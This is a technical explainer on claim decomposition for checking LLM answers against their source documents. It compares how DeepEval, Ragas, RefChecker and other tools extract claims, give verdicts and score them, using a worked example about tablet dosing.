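# Claim decomposition for checking an AI answer against its source documents

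## What it means for an answer to be supported by its source

Claim decomposition is a method for checking whether a language model's answer is supported by the documents it should be based on, called the *source*. One model, the extractor, breaks the answer into *claims*, which are short statements that a reader can check on their own. A second model, the verifier, compares each claim with the source and flags any that conflict with it or have no basis in it.

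A source may be a report that a user pastes in and asks the model to summarize, or passages that a search component finds in a collection and adds to the prompt to help the model answer a question. The second arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Developers use it because what a model learned in training goes out of date, and because models often get details wrong when they answer without a source. They therefore tend to instruct the model to state only what the passages support.

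Models' answers are not always supported by their sources. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had annotators read nearly 18,000 answers that six models wrote from web passages, business records or news articles. In 43.1% of the answers, the annotators found at least one hallucination, meaning a stretch of text that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. The rate varied widely by model. It was 14% for GPT-4 and 66% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 2,965 answers from each. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, report a rate of 35% in a newer collection, but they deliberately picked questions likely to produce errors. The *RAGTruth* models date from 2023 and those in the newer collection are not recent either, so neither figure is an estimate for the systems of late 2026.

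### Faithfulness and truth

An answer is *faithful* to the extent that it keeps to its source, whether or not the source is true. Agreement with the world is a separate property, which *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) and much other work call factuality. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a user who asks who holds it today. A model that copies the name from the passage is faithful but wrong, whereas the new holder's name, given from memory, would be correct but unsupported by the passage. The distinction also applies to fiction, and Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) note in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that a checker working from the Sherlock Holmes stories should accept that Holmes lives at 221B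 Baker Street.

There are reasons to check an answer for faithfulness to its source rather than for truth, even though people presumably want the truth. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. Plans differ and change, so the company's current policy is the authority, and what the model remembers about such plans is of little use. Faithfulness is also more practical to check, because an auditor can settle every claim by reading only the retrieved documents. Niu and colleagues apply this standard even to harmless additions. If a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards and the record doesn't mention this, they count it as a hallucination, but they separately tag details that may well be true so that users can excuse them if they prefer.

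The word "hallucination" has blurred the distinction between faithfulness to a source and factual correctness. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts that the word first meant content without grounds in the input and later came to cover factual error in general. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how this confusion can affect the checking of answers. People labeled 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, and several models judged the same answers against short reference answers. When the prompt asked about faithfulness to the reference, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 answers that the human annotator had accepted and missed only 4 that the annotator had rejected. When the prompt asked about correctness, the wrongful flags fell to 76 and the misses rose to 47. Much of the difference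 came from true details that the reference omitted. A reference answer of a few words omits nearly everything, so the effect is probably smaller, though still present, when the source is a long passage.

When claim decomposition is used to check an answer against its source documents, it tests whether the answer is faithful to them. The verifier reads only those documents and does not search the web to check whether they are correct. If a manual gives the wrong voltage and the answer repeats it, the answer passes.

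### Three relations between a claim and its source

Yu and colleagues analyze an answer about a free trial. Under the source policy, the trial lasts 14 days and is open only to new users, who must verify their identity before activation. A claim *c* can have one of three relations to a source *S*. In the table, "⊨" means "implies" and "¬*c*" means "*c* is false".

| Relation | Condition | Example claim | Label in RAGTruth | Older term |
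|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | *S* ⊨ *c* | The free trial lasts 14 days. | (no label) | (none) |
| Contradicted | *S* ⊨ ¬*c* | Verification is not required. | Conflict | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Unmentioned | neither | The trial includes priority email support. | Baseless information | Extrinsic hallucination |

The older terms come from research on automatic summaries, where *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) applied them to any span of a summary that the input document does not support. A claim is unsupported if the source either contradicts it or doesn't mention it, so "unsupported" is a weaker charge than "contradicted". In an example from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a summary of an article about the Ebola vaccine adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. A reader who has only the article can't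 tell whether the addition is true.

Support for a claim can be spread across several parts of a source. The trial answer also claims that verified new users can get a single seven-day extension. To confirm this, a reader has to combine three sentences of the policy, which separately state which plan qualifies for the extension, which users qualify, and how long it lasts.

Linguists and computer scientists studied for years whether one text implies another, a relation they called *textual entailment*. The *Textual Entailment Search Pilot Task Guidelines* (2009), from the US standards institute NIST, use the standard definition, under which a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This is looser than logical proof. A report that the Airbus A380's second flight went well entails that the plane had made a maiden flight,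 because readers know that a second flight needs a first. Background knowledge may help a reader get from the text to the hypothesis, but it may not establish the hypothesis alone, so a hypothesis can be true without being entailed. For example, one of NIST's test sentences reports that a trial "is expected to start on December 16". It does not entail that the defendant went to court that day, although another article in the same collection confirms that he did. NIST judged one sentence at a time. A checker that treated the whole collection as its source would accept the claim, so the verdict depends on how much text counts as the source.

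Public contests on entailment began in 2005 with a yes-or-no question. By 2008 the organisers had split "no" into contradiction and unknown, which gives the three relations in the table. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released 570,000 labelled sentence pairs in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, and classifiers trained on such data can serve as verifiers. However, people wrote those sentences in an exercise based on image captions, which differs considerably from checking a claim against a long contract.

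RAGTruth further divides both conflicts and baseless information into evident and subtle cases. An *evident conflict* is a direct contradiction, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name, while a *subtle conflict* shifts the meaning, for instance by substituting a term that implies a different severity. *Evident baseless information* is invented detail, and *subtle baseless information* is an inference or sentiment that goes beyond the source. Even an evident conflict can use numbers that appear in the source. In one example, the model recommended having a 3D ultrasound at 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy "for the best pictures", but the passage gives that range as the suitable period for 3D scans and says the best pictures come at 24 to 30 weeks.

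The line between conflict and baseless information is sometimes a matter of convention. Some of the business records in RAGTruth had empty fields, which models tended to treat as "no". Niu and colleagues classified these cases as baseless information because an empty field doesn't mean "no". Overall, baseless information was considerably more common than conflict, especially in question answering. A checker that looks only for contradictions will therefore miss most of the errors.

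### From whole answers to single claims

The full answer about the free trial contains five claims. The policy supports two, contradicts two and does not mention one. It is correct to call the whole answer "unfaithful", but the customer-service team cannot tell from that verdict what to fix. An answer with thirty claims that the policy supports and one that it does not would get the same verdict.

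*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that biographies written by ChatGPT contained about 35 separate pieces of information each. Even single sentences were often hard to label as supported or unsupported, because they held 4.4 pieces on average and 40% of them mixed the two. Some earlier researchers had added a label for partial support, but people disagree about when it applies. Others had required every piece to be supported, which gives a score of zero both to a biography with two thirds of its facts right and to one with a tenth right. Smaller units allow partial credit. They also locate the error and make it easier to find the passage relevant to each part, as Wanner and colleagues point out. In their example, "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" becomes four claims, so a reference work can support the claim that he was a mathematician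 even if it doesn't support the claim that he was French.

The idea is older than language models of this kind. In the early 2000s, assessors at an annual evaluation of summarising systems compared each summary with a single human-written one and estimated, clause by clause, the percentage of its meaning that the summary captured. The estimates were unstable. Assessors agreed with their own earlier ratings only 82% of the time, and some human summaries scored 0.1 while some machine summaries reached 0.5. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) proposed the Pyramid method instead. Annotators compare several human summaries of the same material and identify *summary content units*, pieces of shared meaning no bigger than a clause. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four reported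 that two Libyans were accused (weight 4), and three dated the indictment to 1991 (weight 3). A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for that number of units. Suppose two units have weight 4 and four have weight 3. The best four-unit summary totals 14, so a summary with one unit of weight 4 and three of weight 3 totals 13 and scores 0.93.

A Pyramid score measures whether a summary chose the important content, not whether the source supports it. In the 2009 NIST exercise, the organisers combined these two concerns by rewriting content units as hypotheses and asking systems to search ten news articles for every sentence that entailed one of them. This task is close to claim checking, except that the claims came from human summaries and each was certain to have support somewhere.

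Min and colleagues turned the procedure on text that models had written. Their unit is the *atomic fact*, a short sentence that carries one piece of information, and they compare it explicitly to the summary content unit. For an answer *y* with a list of atomic facts *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

*f*(*y*) = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of facts in *A*).

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it does not decline. Human annotators checked model-written biographies against Wikipedia and scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, at 71.5%. *OpenFActScore* (2025) calls the two steps atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation.

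Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the definition: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but a set of retrieved passages from different years may not. The loose definition of entailment already weakens the first assumption. Under the second, facts are no longer weighted by importance as they were in the Pyramid method, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong middle name. The score also ignores omissions, so one biography of Mary I of England scores high despite leaving out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

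These models were generally not given Wikipedia when they wrote, so turning the score into a measure of faithfulness means replacing *C* with the documents they actually received. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists this measure, defining faithfulness as the number of claims in the answer that the given context supports, divided by the total number of claims in the answer.

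### How to measure a checker

Researchers count a checker's mistakes by comparing its verdicts with human labels. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 100 are unsupported, and the checker's task is to detect those 100.

| | Claim is unsupported | Claim is supported |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 80 (true positives, TP) | 90 (false positives, FP) |
| Checker passes it | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 810 (true negatives, TN) |

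The 90 false positives are *false alarms*. Four measures follow from the table:

- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 80/170, or 47%.
- **Recall** is the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches: TP / (TP + FN) = 80/100, or 80%.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 59%. It is high only when both are.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the accuracy on unsupported claims (80%) and on supported ones (810/900, or 90%), here 85%.

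The checker's plain accuracy would be 89%. A checker that never flagged anything would score higher, at 90%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. Precision and F1 also depend on how many claims are unsupported. If half of the 1,000 claims were unsupported and the checker's rates of correct and false flags stayed the same, its precision would rise from 47% to 89%, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 85%. F1 scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different shares of unsupported claims. Min and colleagues use "factual precision" to mean the share of an answer's claims that are supported, so their score describes the answer rather than the checker.

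Yu and colleagues report a precision of 0.845, a recall of 0.718 and an F1 of 0.776 for their checker on 408 answers from RAGTruth. About 15 in every 100 answers it flagged were fine, and it missed about 28 in every 100 faulty ones. These figures use revised labels. The original annotators had marked 86 hallucinated spans in the 408 answers, but two independent reviewers later re-annotated the answers and raised the count to 865. Under the original labels, many correct flags would have counted as false alarms.

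## How the published tools extract and compare claims

Several open-source packages check answers claim by claim, and their documentation and prompts show how. Three of them differ in what they split or how they write each claim. DeepEval, from Confident AI, extracts facts from the source as well as claims from the answer. Ragas splits only the answer and has the verifier read the retrieved passages directly. *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) also leaves the source whole, but it writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object.

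In all three tools, a developer supplies the question, the answer and the source, and the tool puts them into prompts for a language model. Only DeepEval runs all four steps of a full pipeline separately.

| Step | DeepEval | Ragas | RefChecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source facts | Reads the passages and returns a list of facts | (none) | (none) |
| Claims | Reads the answer and returns a list of sentences | Reads the question and answer and returns a list of sentences | Reads the question and answer and returns triplets |
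| Verdicts | Compares the claims with the source facts and returns "yes", "no" or "idk" for each | Compares the claims with the passages and returns a reason and a 1 or 0 for each | Compares one claim with the passages and returns one word |
| Reason | Returns a short explanation of the score | (none) | (none) |

Suppose a medicine leaflet reads, "Adults may take one 500 mg tablet every six hours, at most three in 24 hours." A model given this leaflet answers, "Adults can take one 500 mg tablet every six hours, up to four a day. The tablets work best with food." The leaflet allows only three tablets in 24 hours, but the mistake is easy to make because a day has room for four six-hour intervals. The leaflet doesn't mention food.

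### Listing the facts in the source

DeepEval starts by turning the passages into a list of short statements, which its developers call "truths". From the leaflet, a careful model might extract three:

1. Adults may take one 500 mg tablet at a time.
2. Adults may take a tablet every six hours.
3. Adults may take at most three tablets in 24 hours.

The verifier then works from this list. DeepEval's *Turn Faithfulness*, which documents the conversational version of the check, describes the sequence most explicitly. The tool extracts truths from the retrieved passages, generates claims from the assistant's replies, and checks whether each claim contradicts the truths. DeepEvalEx, a version for the programming language Elixir, follows the same sequence and, according to its developers, takes its algorithms and prompt templates from the original. Its *Faithfulness Metric* lists four kinds of model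 call, for truths, claims, verdicts and the reason. The result includes the list of truths, so a developer can see what the verifier checked the claims against.

Extracting facts from the source first can help when the source is long, because it is easier to compare four claims with three facts than with a whole leaflet of warnings and ingredients. A company that checks hundreds of answers against one returns policy could also extract the facts once, have an employee correct them, and reuse them for every answer. DeepEval's documented sequence includes the extraction in each check, so a team would have to set up the reuse itself. Reuse also helps less when each question retrieves different passages.

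The verifier can't use source facts that the extractor left out. If the extractor drops the third fact about the tablets, the verifier has only the dose and the interval. It may label the answer's claim about a daily maximum as unmentioned, which DeepEval doesn't penalize by default. Or it may calculate that six-hour intervals allow four tablets a day and label the claim as supported. Either way, the check misses the answer's most dangerous error, which the original sentence would have exposed. Omissions can also cause false alarms. If the interval is missing from the list, a correct claim about it has no support and will be flagged when the developer has chosen to penalize unmentioned claims.

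Developers can cause such omissions on purpose. DeepEval's *Faithfulness* describes a setting, `truths_extraction_limit`, that caps the number of source facts, and the evaluating model keeps those it ranks as most important. There is no cap by default. A cap makes sense for a long source with a lot of trivial detail, but a fact's importance in the source is a poor predictor of whether a particular answer will get it wrong. With a cap of two, the model would have to discard one of the three facts about the tablets, all of which are relevant to safety.

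The documentation is inconsistent about what the cap covers. For conversations, DeepEval applies it to each document, and so does DeepEvalEx. The documentation for single answers gives a maximum for the retrieved context without mentioning documents, so a cap of ten with five passages could allow ten facts or fifty. Confident AI's *Faithfulness*, which covers the company's hosted service, describes the cap as a limit on truths extracted from the *answer*. This is probably a slip, since the other descriptions all tie the cap to the source.

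### Listing the claims in the answer

All three tools have a model split the answer. A good list for the tablets would contain four claims:

1. Adults can take one 500 mg tablet at a time. (dose)
2. Adults can take a tablet every six hours. (interval)
3. Adults can take up to four tablets a day. (daily maximum)
4. The tablets work best with food. (food)

None of the tools sets the number of claims in advance, so an extractor could reasonably return the answer's first sentence as two claims or even one. The amount of text each verdict covers would depend on how the sentence was divided.

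In DeepEval, the function that builds the extraction prompt takes only the answer, and the model returns JSON, a structured text format, with a list named "claims". Developers can replace the prompt, and the documentation includes a sample replacement. The sample instructs the model to produce a comprehensive list of the facts that can be inferred from the text. It includes one worked example, in which the text "CNN claims that the sun is 3 times smaller than earth" produces an empty list of claims. An extractor that generalized from this example might skip all reported statements. If the answer about the tablets had begun with "The manufacturer says", its claim about four tablets might never be checked.

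Ragas gives the extractor both the question and the answer, as the sample inputs in Ragas' *Modifying prompts in metrics* show. The instruction is to analyze the complexity of each sentence in the answer and break the sentence into statements. In the prompt's worked example about Albert Einstein, every statement begins with his full name, so that a verifier can understand each one on its own.

Giving the extractor the user's question matters most when the answer is short. If a user asks how many tablets an adult can take in a day and the model replies "Four", the reply alone contains no claim that can be checked. An extractor that also has the question can write "Adults can take four tablets a day." Hu and colleagues include a similar example in their extraction prompt. The question is how long Andre Weiss was at the University of Dijon, the answer is "11 years", and the extracted claim combines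 the two.

Their prompt asks for a knowledge graph, meaning a set of facts that each link two things by a named relation. The model writes one triplet per line, in the form ("subject", "predicate", "object"). In the prompt's longer example, two sentences about a Tesla robot become seven triplets. For the tablets, the output could look like this:

```
("Adults", "can take at one time", "one 500 mg tablet")
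("Adults", "can take a tablet every", "six hours")
("Adults", "can take per day up to", "four tablets")
("The tablets", "work best with", "food")
```

Hu and colleagues chose triplets because the usual units, short phrases and clauses, are hard to define, which makes it difficult to write good examples for a model to imitate. They also found that these units can overlap. Triplets have clearer boundaries, and they suit fields that already store knowledge in this form. For example, González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025) break biomedical answers into triplets and check each one against both the retrieved text and an existing knowledge graph.

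The daily maximum, however, involves a group of people, a quantity and a period, and a triplet has slots for only two of these besides the relation. In the third line above, the period is in the relation. An extractor that wrote ("Adults", "can take up to", "four tablets") would have lost the period, and the verifier could not tell whether the claim was about a day or a week. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that (Trump, president of, US) was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

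Their prompt also instructs the extractor, partly in capitals, that its task is extraction and that it should ignore whether the answer is factual. This warning is sensible because a model might otherwise change "four tablets" in the answer to "three tablets" to match a medicine's usual dose, and the verifier would then approve a claim that isn't in the answer.

### Giving each claim a verdict

If the verifier makes no mistakes, the four claims about the tablets receive these verdicts:

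| Claim | Relation to the source | DeepEval | Ragas | RefChecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Supported | yes | 1 | Entailment |
| Interval | Supported | yes | 1 | Entailment |
| Daily maximum | Contradicted | no | 0 | Contradiction |
| Food | Unmentioned | idk | 0 | Neutral |

*Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, by a DeepEval user called eyanpen, quotes two of the instructions for the tool's verifier. The verifier may answer "no" only if the context "DIRECTLY CONTRADICTS the claim", and it should answer "idk" ("I don't know") if the context doesn't back up the claim. Both instructions warn against relying on prior knowledge. The verifier outputs JSON with a verdict for each claim and, in some cases, a reason.

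DeepEval defines a claim as truthful if it doesn't contradict any facts in the retrieved context, and *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) identifies this emphasis on contradiction as the difference between DeepEval and Ragas. But DeepEval's FAQ says that a true claim counts as unfaithful if the retrieved text doesn't contain it, and Confident AI also describes the check as counting *supported* claims. Those descriptions would fit Ragas better. The code very likely passes "idk" claims by default, since the definition, the Elixir version and eyanpen's test results all indicate this.

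Ragas has only two verdicts. Its verifier receives the passages and the whole list of claims, and it returns each claim with a reason and a 1 or a 0. In an example from Ragas, the context describes machine learning as a field within artificial intelligence, and one of the claims is that machine learning uses statistical techniques. The example's reason notes that the context doesn't mention such techniques, and the verdict is 0. By the same standard, the record for the claim about food would be:

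```
{"statement": "The tablets work best with food.",
 "reason": "The context doesn't mention food.",
 "verdict": 0}
```

This harmless addition and the wrong daily maximum both get a 0, so a pharmacist would need to read the reasons to tell them apart. The two-way verdict goes back at least to December 2023, when shahules786 (2023) posted a Ragas prompt that allowed only "Yes" (1) or "No" (0). A later prompt in *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of answers to climate questions, is more specific. It gives a claim a 1 if the verifier can directly infer it from the context and a 0 otherwise.

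It is less clear how much background knowledge "directly infer" allows. In an example from Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the answer states that the first Super Bowl took place on January 15, 1967. The only retrieved passage gives that date for the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" and never mentions "Super Bowl". The claim still passes, and the answer gets a perfect score. The verifier must have used background knowledge that the two names refer to the same game. This fits NIST's loose definition of entailment, and most users would presumably want the answer to pass.

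RefChecker's prompt is stricter. Hu and colleagues tell the verifier to compare only the reference and the claim, without using its own knowledge. A verifier that took this literally would label the Super Bowl claim Neutral. DeepEval's similar warning may also cause problems. eyanpen describes an answer that summed up a technical procedure as close cooperation among many network components. The context described the individual steps, but the verifier returned "idk" because no passage directly confirmed the overall description.

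Retrieved passages can also disagree with each other. RefChecker's instructions tell the verifier to label a claim Entailment if *any* passage supports it, and to consider contradiction only if none does. Under DeepEval's definition, a claim fails if it contradicts any fact in the context. Neither rule takes account of which passage is current. If a search returns both the current leaflet and an old edition that allowed four tablets a day, RefChecker's rule would accept the answer's daily maximum because the old edition supports it, whereas DeepEval's rule, read literally, would reject it because the current leaflet contradicts it.

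The tools also differ in how many claims the verifier checks at once. Ragas puts the whole list into one prompt. RefChecker's prompt contains a single claim, together with the question and the full reference, so an answer with 35 claims needs 35 prompts. Checking claims separately prevents the verdict on one from influencing the next, but the verifier has to process the source again for each claim.

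### Explaining the result

DeepEval's last step is to generate a short explanation of the score. This step is on by default, and according to DeepEvalEx, turning it off saves one model call. In the tablet example, a useful explanation would be that the limit is four tablets a day in the answer but three in the leaflet.

The explanation is written after the verdicts, without rechecking them. In one of eyanpen's tests, the retrieved passages contained little more than a table of contents, and the verifier answered "idk" to all 20 claims in a detailed technical answer. The answer still got a perfect score, with the explanation that there were no contradictions and that it "fully aligns with the retrieval context". There were no contradictions, but the claim of full alignment was false because the context supported none of the claims. Anyone who wants to know why an answer passed should therefore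 read the individual verdicts, which DeepEval prints with its other intermediate steps if the developer turns on `verbose_mode`.

Ragas has no separate explanation step because each verdict comes with its own reason. In its examples, the reason comes before the verdict. Language models write from left to right, so a model that follows this order must write its reason before it gives a 1 or a 0. In the DeepEval verdicts that eyanpen reproduces, the verdict comes first, so the reason can end up justifying a verdict the model has already given. The order probably matters less for recent models that reason at length before they answer.

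RefChecker's verifier must give its verdict in a single word. To show users where a verdict came from, Hu and colleagues added a separate component that represents the meaning of stretches of the answer and the source as numbers, then matches them to the parts of each triplet. They call this support rudimentary because the matches have unclear boundaries and rest on shallow similarity. The component might well present a sentence about taking a different medicine with food as evidence for the claim about the tablets.

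### Merging the steps or replacing the model

One model call can both extract and check claims. *WinSyn* (2026), which evaluates question answering over company documents, uses a single prompt for these steps. The model breaks the answer into claims, searches the passages for evidence, and marks each claim as supported, partially supported or unsupported. It also gives a brief reason and names the passage that supports the claim, so a person checking the answer can go straight to that passage.

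Two instructions in this prompt would affect the verdicts on the tablet claims. The prompt defines a claim as partially supported if the passages contain related evidence that doesn't fully confirm it. The leaflet gives a daily maximum, so a lenient verifier might put the contradicted claim in this category. The prompt also has the model mark common knowledge as supported. Many medicines are easier on the stomach with food, so a verifier might accept the last claim even though the leaflet doesn't mention it. Both instructions are reasonable for office questions, where nobody wants trivial remarks flagged, but they are much less suitable for a dosage.

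Other developers keep the steps separate and replace the general-purpose verifier with a smaller model. Ragas can use HHEM-2.1-Open, a free classifier that Vectara, a company, trained to detect hallucinations. RefChecker can use classifiers trained on textual entailment, but these accept only short inputs, so Hu and colleagues split long sources into pieces of, for instance, 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and combine the results. If a claim depends on two distant sentences, the classifier may then never receive both at once. According to RefChecker's package description, developers can run and configure the extractor, the checker and the rules for combining verdicts separately, which makes such replacements easy to test.

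DeepEval has two further modes built around a specialized model called Jev. In the first, a language model still extracts the claims, and Jev estimates the probability that the answer to one yes-or-no question about each claim is "yes". A claim counts as truthful above 0.65, contradictory below 0.35, and borderline in between. A borderline result reflects Jev's uncertainty, which is different from the source not addressing the claim, because a verifier can have high confidence that the leaflet doesn't mention food.

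In the second mode, Jev receives the whole answer and the source passages, without a list of claims. It judges whether the passages support every factual claim, whether any claim contradicts them, and how much of the answer has a basis in them. This is *whole-answer judging*, the main alternative to claim decomposition, and DeepEval offers it under the same metric name. For the tablets, the explanation would list only the three judgments and their probabilities, without identifying the faulty sentence.

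### Instructions and accuracy

Documentation and prompts show what task a tool gives a model, but not how often the model does it correctly. The same tool can also behave differently from one installation to the next. Users of *deepeval 4.3.5* (Ip, 2026), released on November 24, 2026, can, for example, choose the model, the mode, the cap on source facts and the wording of the prompts, and any of these can change the verdicts on an unchanged answer. Ragas encourages developers to adapt its prompts to their own field and puts the possible gain in accuracy at 10 to 20%, but doesn't describe a test behind that figure.

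A verifier's accuracy can depend heavily on the model alone. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the same verdict prompt and compared the results with human labels on about 11,000 triplets. GPT-4 chose the right label 75% of the time and Claude 2 only 52%. Claude 2 was especially bad at recognizing claims that the source doesn't mention. Of the 2,622 triplets that human annotators labeled Neutral, it labeled 226 Neutral and 1,830 as contradictions. A verifier like that would probably mark the claim about food as contradicted by the leaflet.

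Hu and colleagues suspected that the models were using information from their training, even though the prompt forbids it. To test this, they had GPT-4-Turbo blank out the part of the source that mentioned a triplet's subject or object, then asked for a new verdict, which should be Neutral without the evidence. On GPT-3.5's answers to questions with retrieved web passages, GPT-4 still labeled 59% of the triplets Entailment, and Claude 2 labeled 60% that way. RoBERTa-NLI, a small entailment classifier, correctly labeled 80% Neutral. GPT-4-Turbo may have left some evidence in place, so the test probably exaggerates how much the verifiers relied on training. GPT-4 and Claude 2 also date from 2023, and DeepEval's current default, GPT-5.4, is likely to follow such instructions more reliably.

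## How verdicts become a score

For the answer about the tablets, an accurate verifier labels two claims as supported, one as contradicted and one as unmentioned. Developers usually want a single number, which they can calculate from these verdicts in several ways. The score is 0.50 if it measures the share of claims the leaflet supports (2 of 4), or 0.75 if it measures the share the leaflet doesn't contradict (3 of 4). If every claim must have support, the answer fails.

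Tools then compare the score with a threshold. DeepEval's default threshold is 0.5, so an answer that recommends too many tablets a day would pass whether the scoring rule gives it 0.50 or 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the value in DeepEval's sample code, it would pass only under the rule that gives it 0.75.

### Claims the source doesn't mention

By default, DeepEval passes unmentioned claims. The developers of DeepEvalEx, who ported their version from DeepEval's own scoring file, give the formula as

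score = (supported claims + unmentioned claims) / all claims.

eyanpen gives an equivalent formula for the original tool, and it reproduces the perfect score for the answer whose 20 claims all received "idk": (20 − 0) / 20 = 1.00. DeepEval's option `penalize_ambiguous_claims`, which is off by default, makes "idk" claims count as failures. With the option on, that answer scores 0 and the tablet answer drops from 0.75 to 0.50.

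The FAQ's statement that a true claim counts as unfaithful if it is absent from the retrieved text therefore holds only with the option on. If such claims failed anyway, the option would have no purpose. The default also looks deliberate, since older documentation from Confident AI describes the metric as "more concerned with contradictions". The `strict_mode` setting turns every score below 1 into 0, but it probably wouldn't lower the score of eyanpen's answer, which was already 1.

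Penalizing unmentioned claims can also lower the score of a good answer, because verifiers sometimes return "idk" for a fair summary of several passages. eyanpen suggests rewriting the verifier's instructions to accept reasonable summaries, but warns that this changes what the metric measures.

Other tools score the same verdicts differently. Mastra's *Faithfulness scorer*, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, uses the verdicts "yes", "no" and "unsure", and only "yes" adds to the score. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) describes some systems that leave uncertain claims out of the calculation and others that give them half a point. The evaluation package Axion gives unmentioned claims 0 and contradicted claims −1, then raises any negative average to 0. In its strict mode, which its developers recommend for legal,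 medical and financial uses, unmentioned claims also get −1.

| Points for an unmentioned claim | Points for a contradicted claim | Tablet answer | Answer with 20 unmentioned claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| left out | 0 | 0.67 | no score |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A score of 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule that produced it. DeepEval's mode for judging the whole answer uses another rule. It averages three judgments from the model, giving double weight to whether every claim is supported. If the model gave the tablet answer 0 for support, 0 for the absence of contradictions and 0.5 for how much of the answer has a basis in the source, the score would be (2 × 0 + 0 + 0.5) / 4, or about 0.13.

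### Credit for partial support

The formula in *WinSyn* gives half a point for each partially supported claim:

score = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / all claims.

Half credit makes sense when the extractor has left several details in one claim and the source confirms most of them. However, it gives two partially supported claims the same score as one supported claim and one invented claim. The score also depends on how strict the verifier is. A strict verifier would give the tablet answer 0.50. A lenient one that labeled the daily maximum as partially supported and accepted the food advice as common knowledge would give it 3.5 / 4, or 0.88, which is higher than any of the tablet answer's scores in the table above.

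### From the average to the worst claim

Under a *logical AND*, an answer passes only if every claim passes. If each verdict is 1 or 0, this is the same as taking the minimum. Verifiers can also return graded scores, such as probabilities, and then there are useful rules between the average and the minimum. Meshkov uses a single formula for all of them, the *power mean*:

*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

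Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the claims' scores. Lowering *p* gives the lowest-scoring claims more influence. Suppose three claims score 0.9 and a fourth scores 0.1.

| Rule | *p* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) | 1 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0 (as a limit) | 0.52 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.30 |
| Minimum | −∞ (as a limit) | 0.10 |

If any claim scores exactly 0, the last three rules all give 0. So with yes-or-no verdicts, the geometric and harmonic means are more complicated ways to compute a logical AND.

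Meshkov lets the developer choose *p* through a setting called temperature, from 0.1 (strict) to 1.0 (lenient). His verifier grades each claim on five levels worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and a further penalty grows with the share of claims at 0. If both faulty tablet claims got 0 and the other two got 1.0, the answer would score 0 at temperature 0.1, 0.25 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 0.9. Changing the temperature requires no new model calls because the verdicts stay the same.

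Meshkov tested his method on 172 news summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5 for consistency with the article. He compared each tool's scores with the experts' ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. With GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier, Ragas reached 0.676, Meshkov's method 0.642 to 0.667 depending on the temperature, and DeepEval 0.395. DeepEval's lenient treatment of unmentioned claims may explain part of the gap. But the tools also use different prompts, and Meshkov lists DeepEval's verdicts as "Fully, Partially, Not", which doesn't match the labels that eyanpen and DeepEvalEx report.

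His tests on a fixed set of verdicts are more informative about the scoring rule. Replacing the adjustable mean with an ordinary average lowered the correlation only from 0.667 to 0.663, and three other sets of values for the five levels gave 0.664 to 0.669. Removing the penalty for claims at 0 lowered it to 0.610, and reducing the five levels to two lowered it to 0.615. For ranking summaries, penalizing wholly unsupported claims mattered far more than the choice of mean. But the experts were rating overall consistency, so the result doesn't show which rule best catches a single dangerous error.

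### HallDetect

HallDetect, the August 2026 system described in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, combines graded scores using a rule close to logical AND. A small language model copies up to ten claims from the answer word for word. The verifier, an entailment classifier with 435 million parameters, then estimates the probabilities that a passage implies a claim, contradicts it, or does neither.

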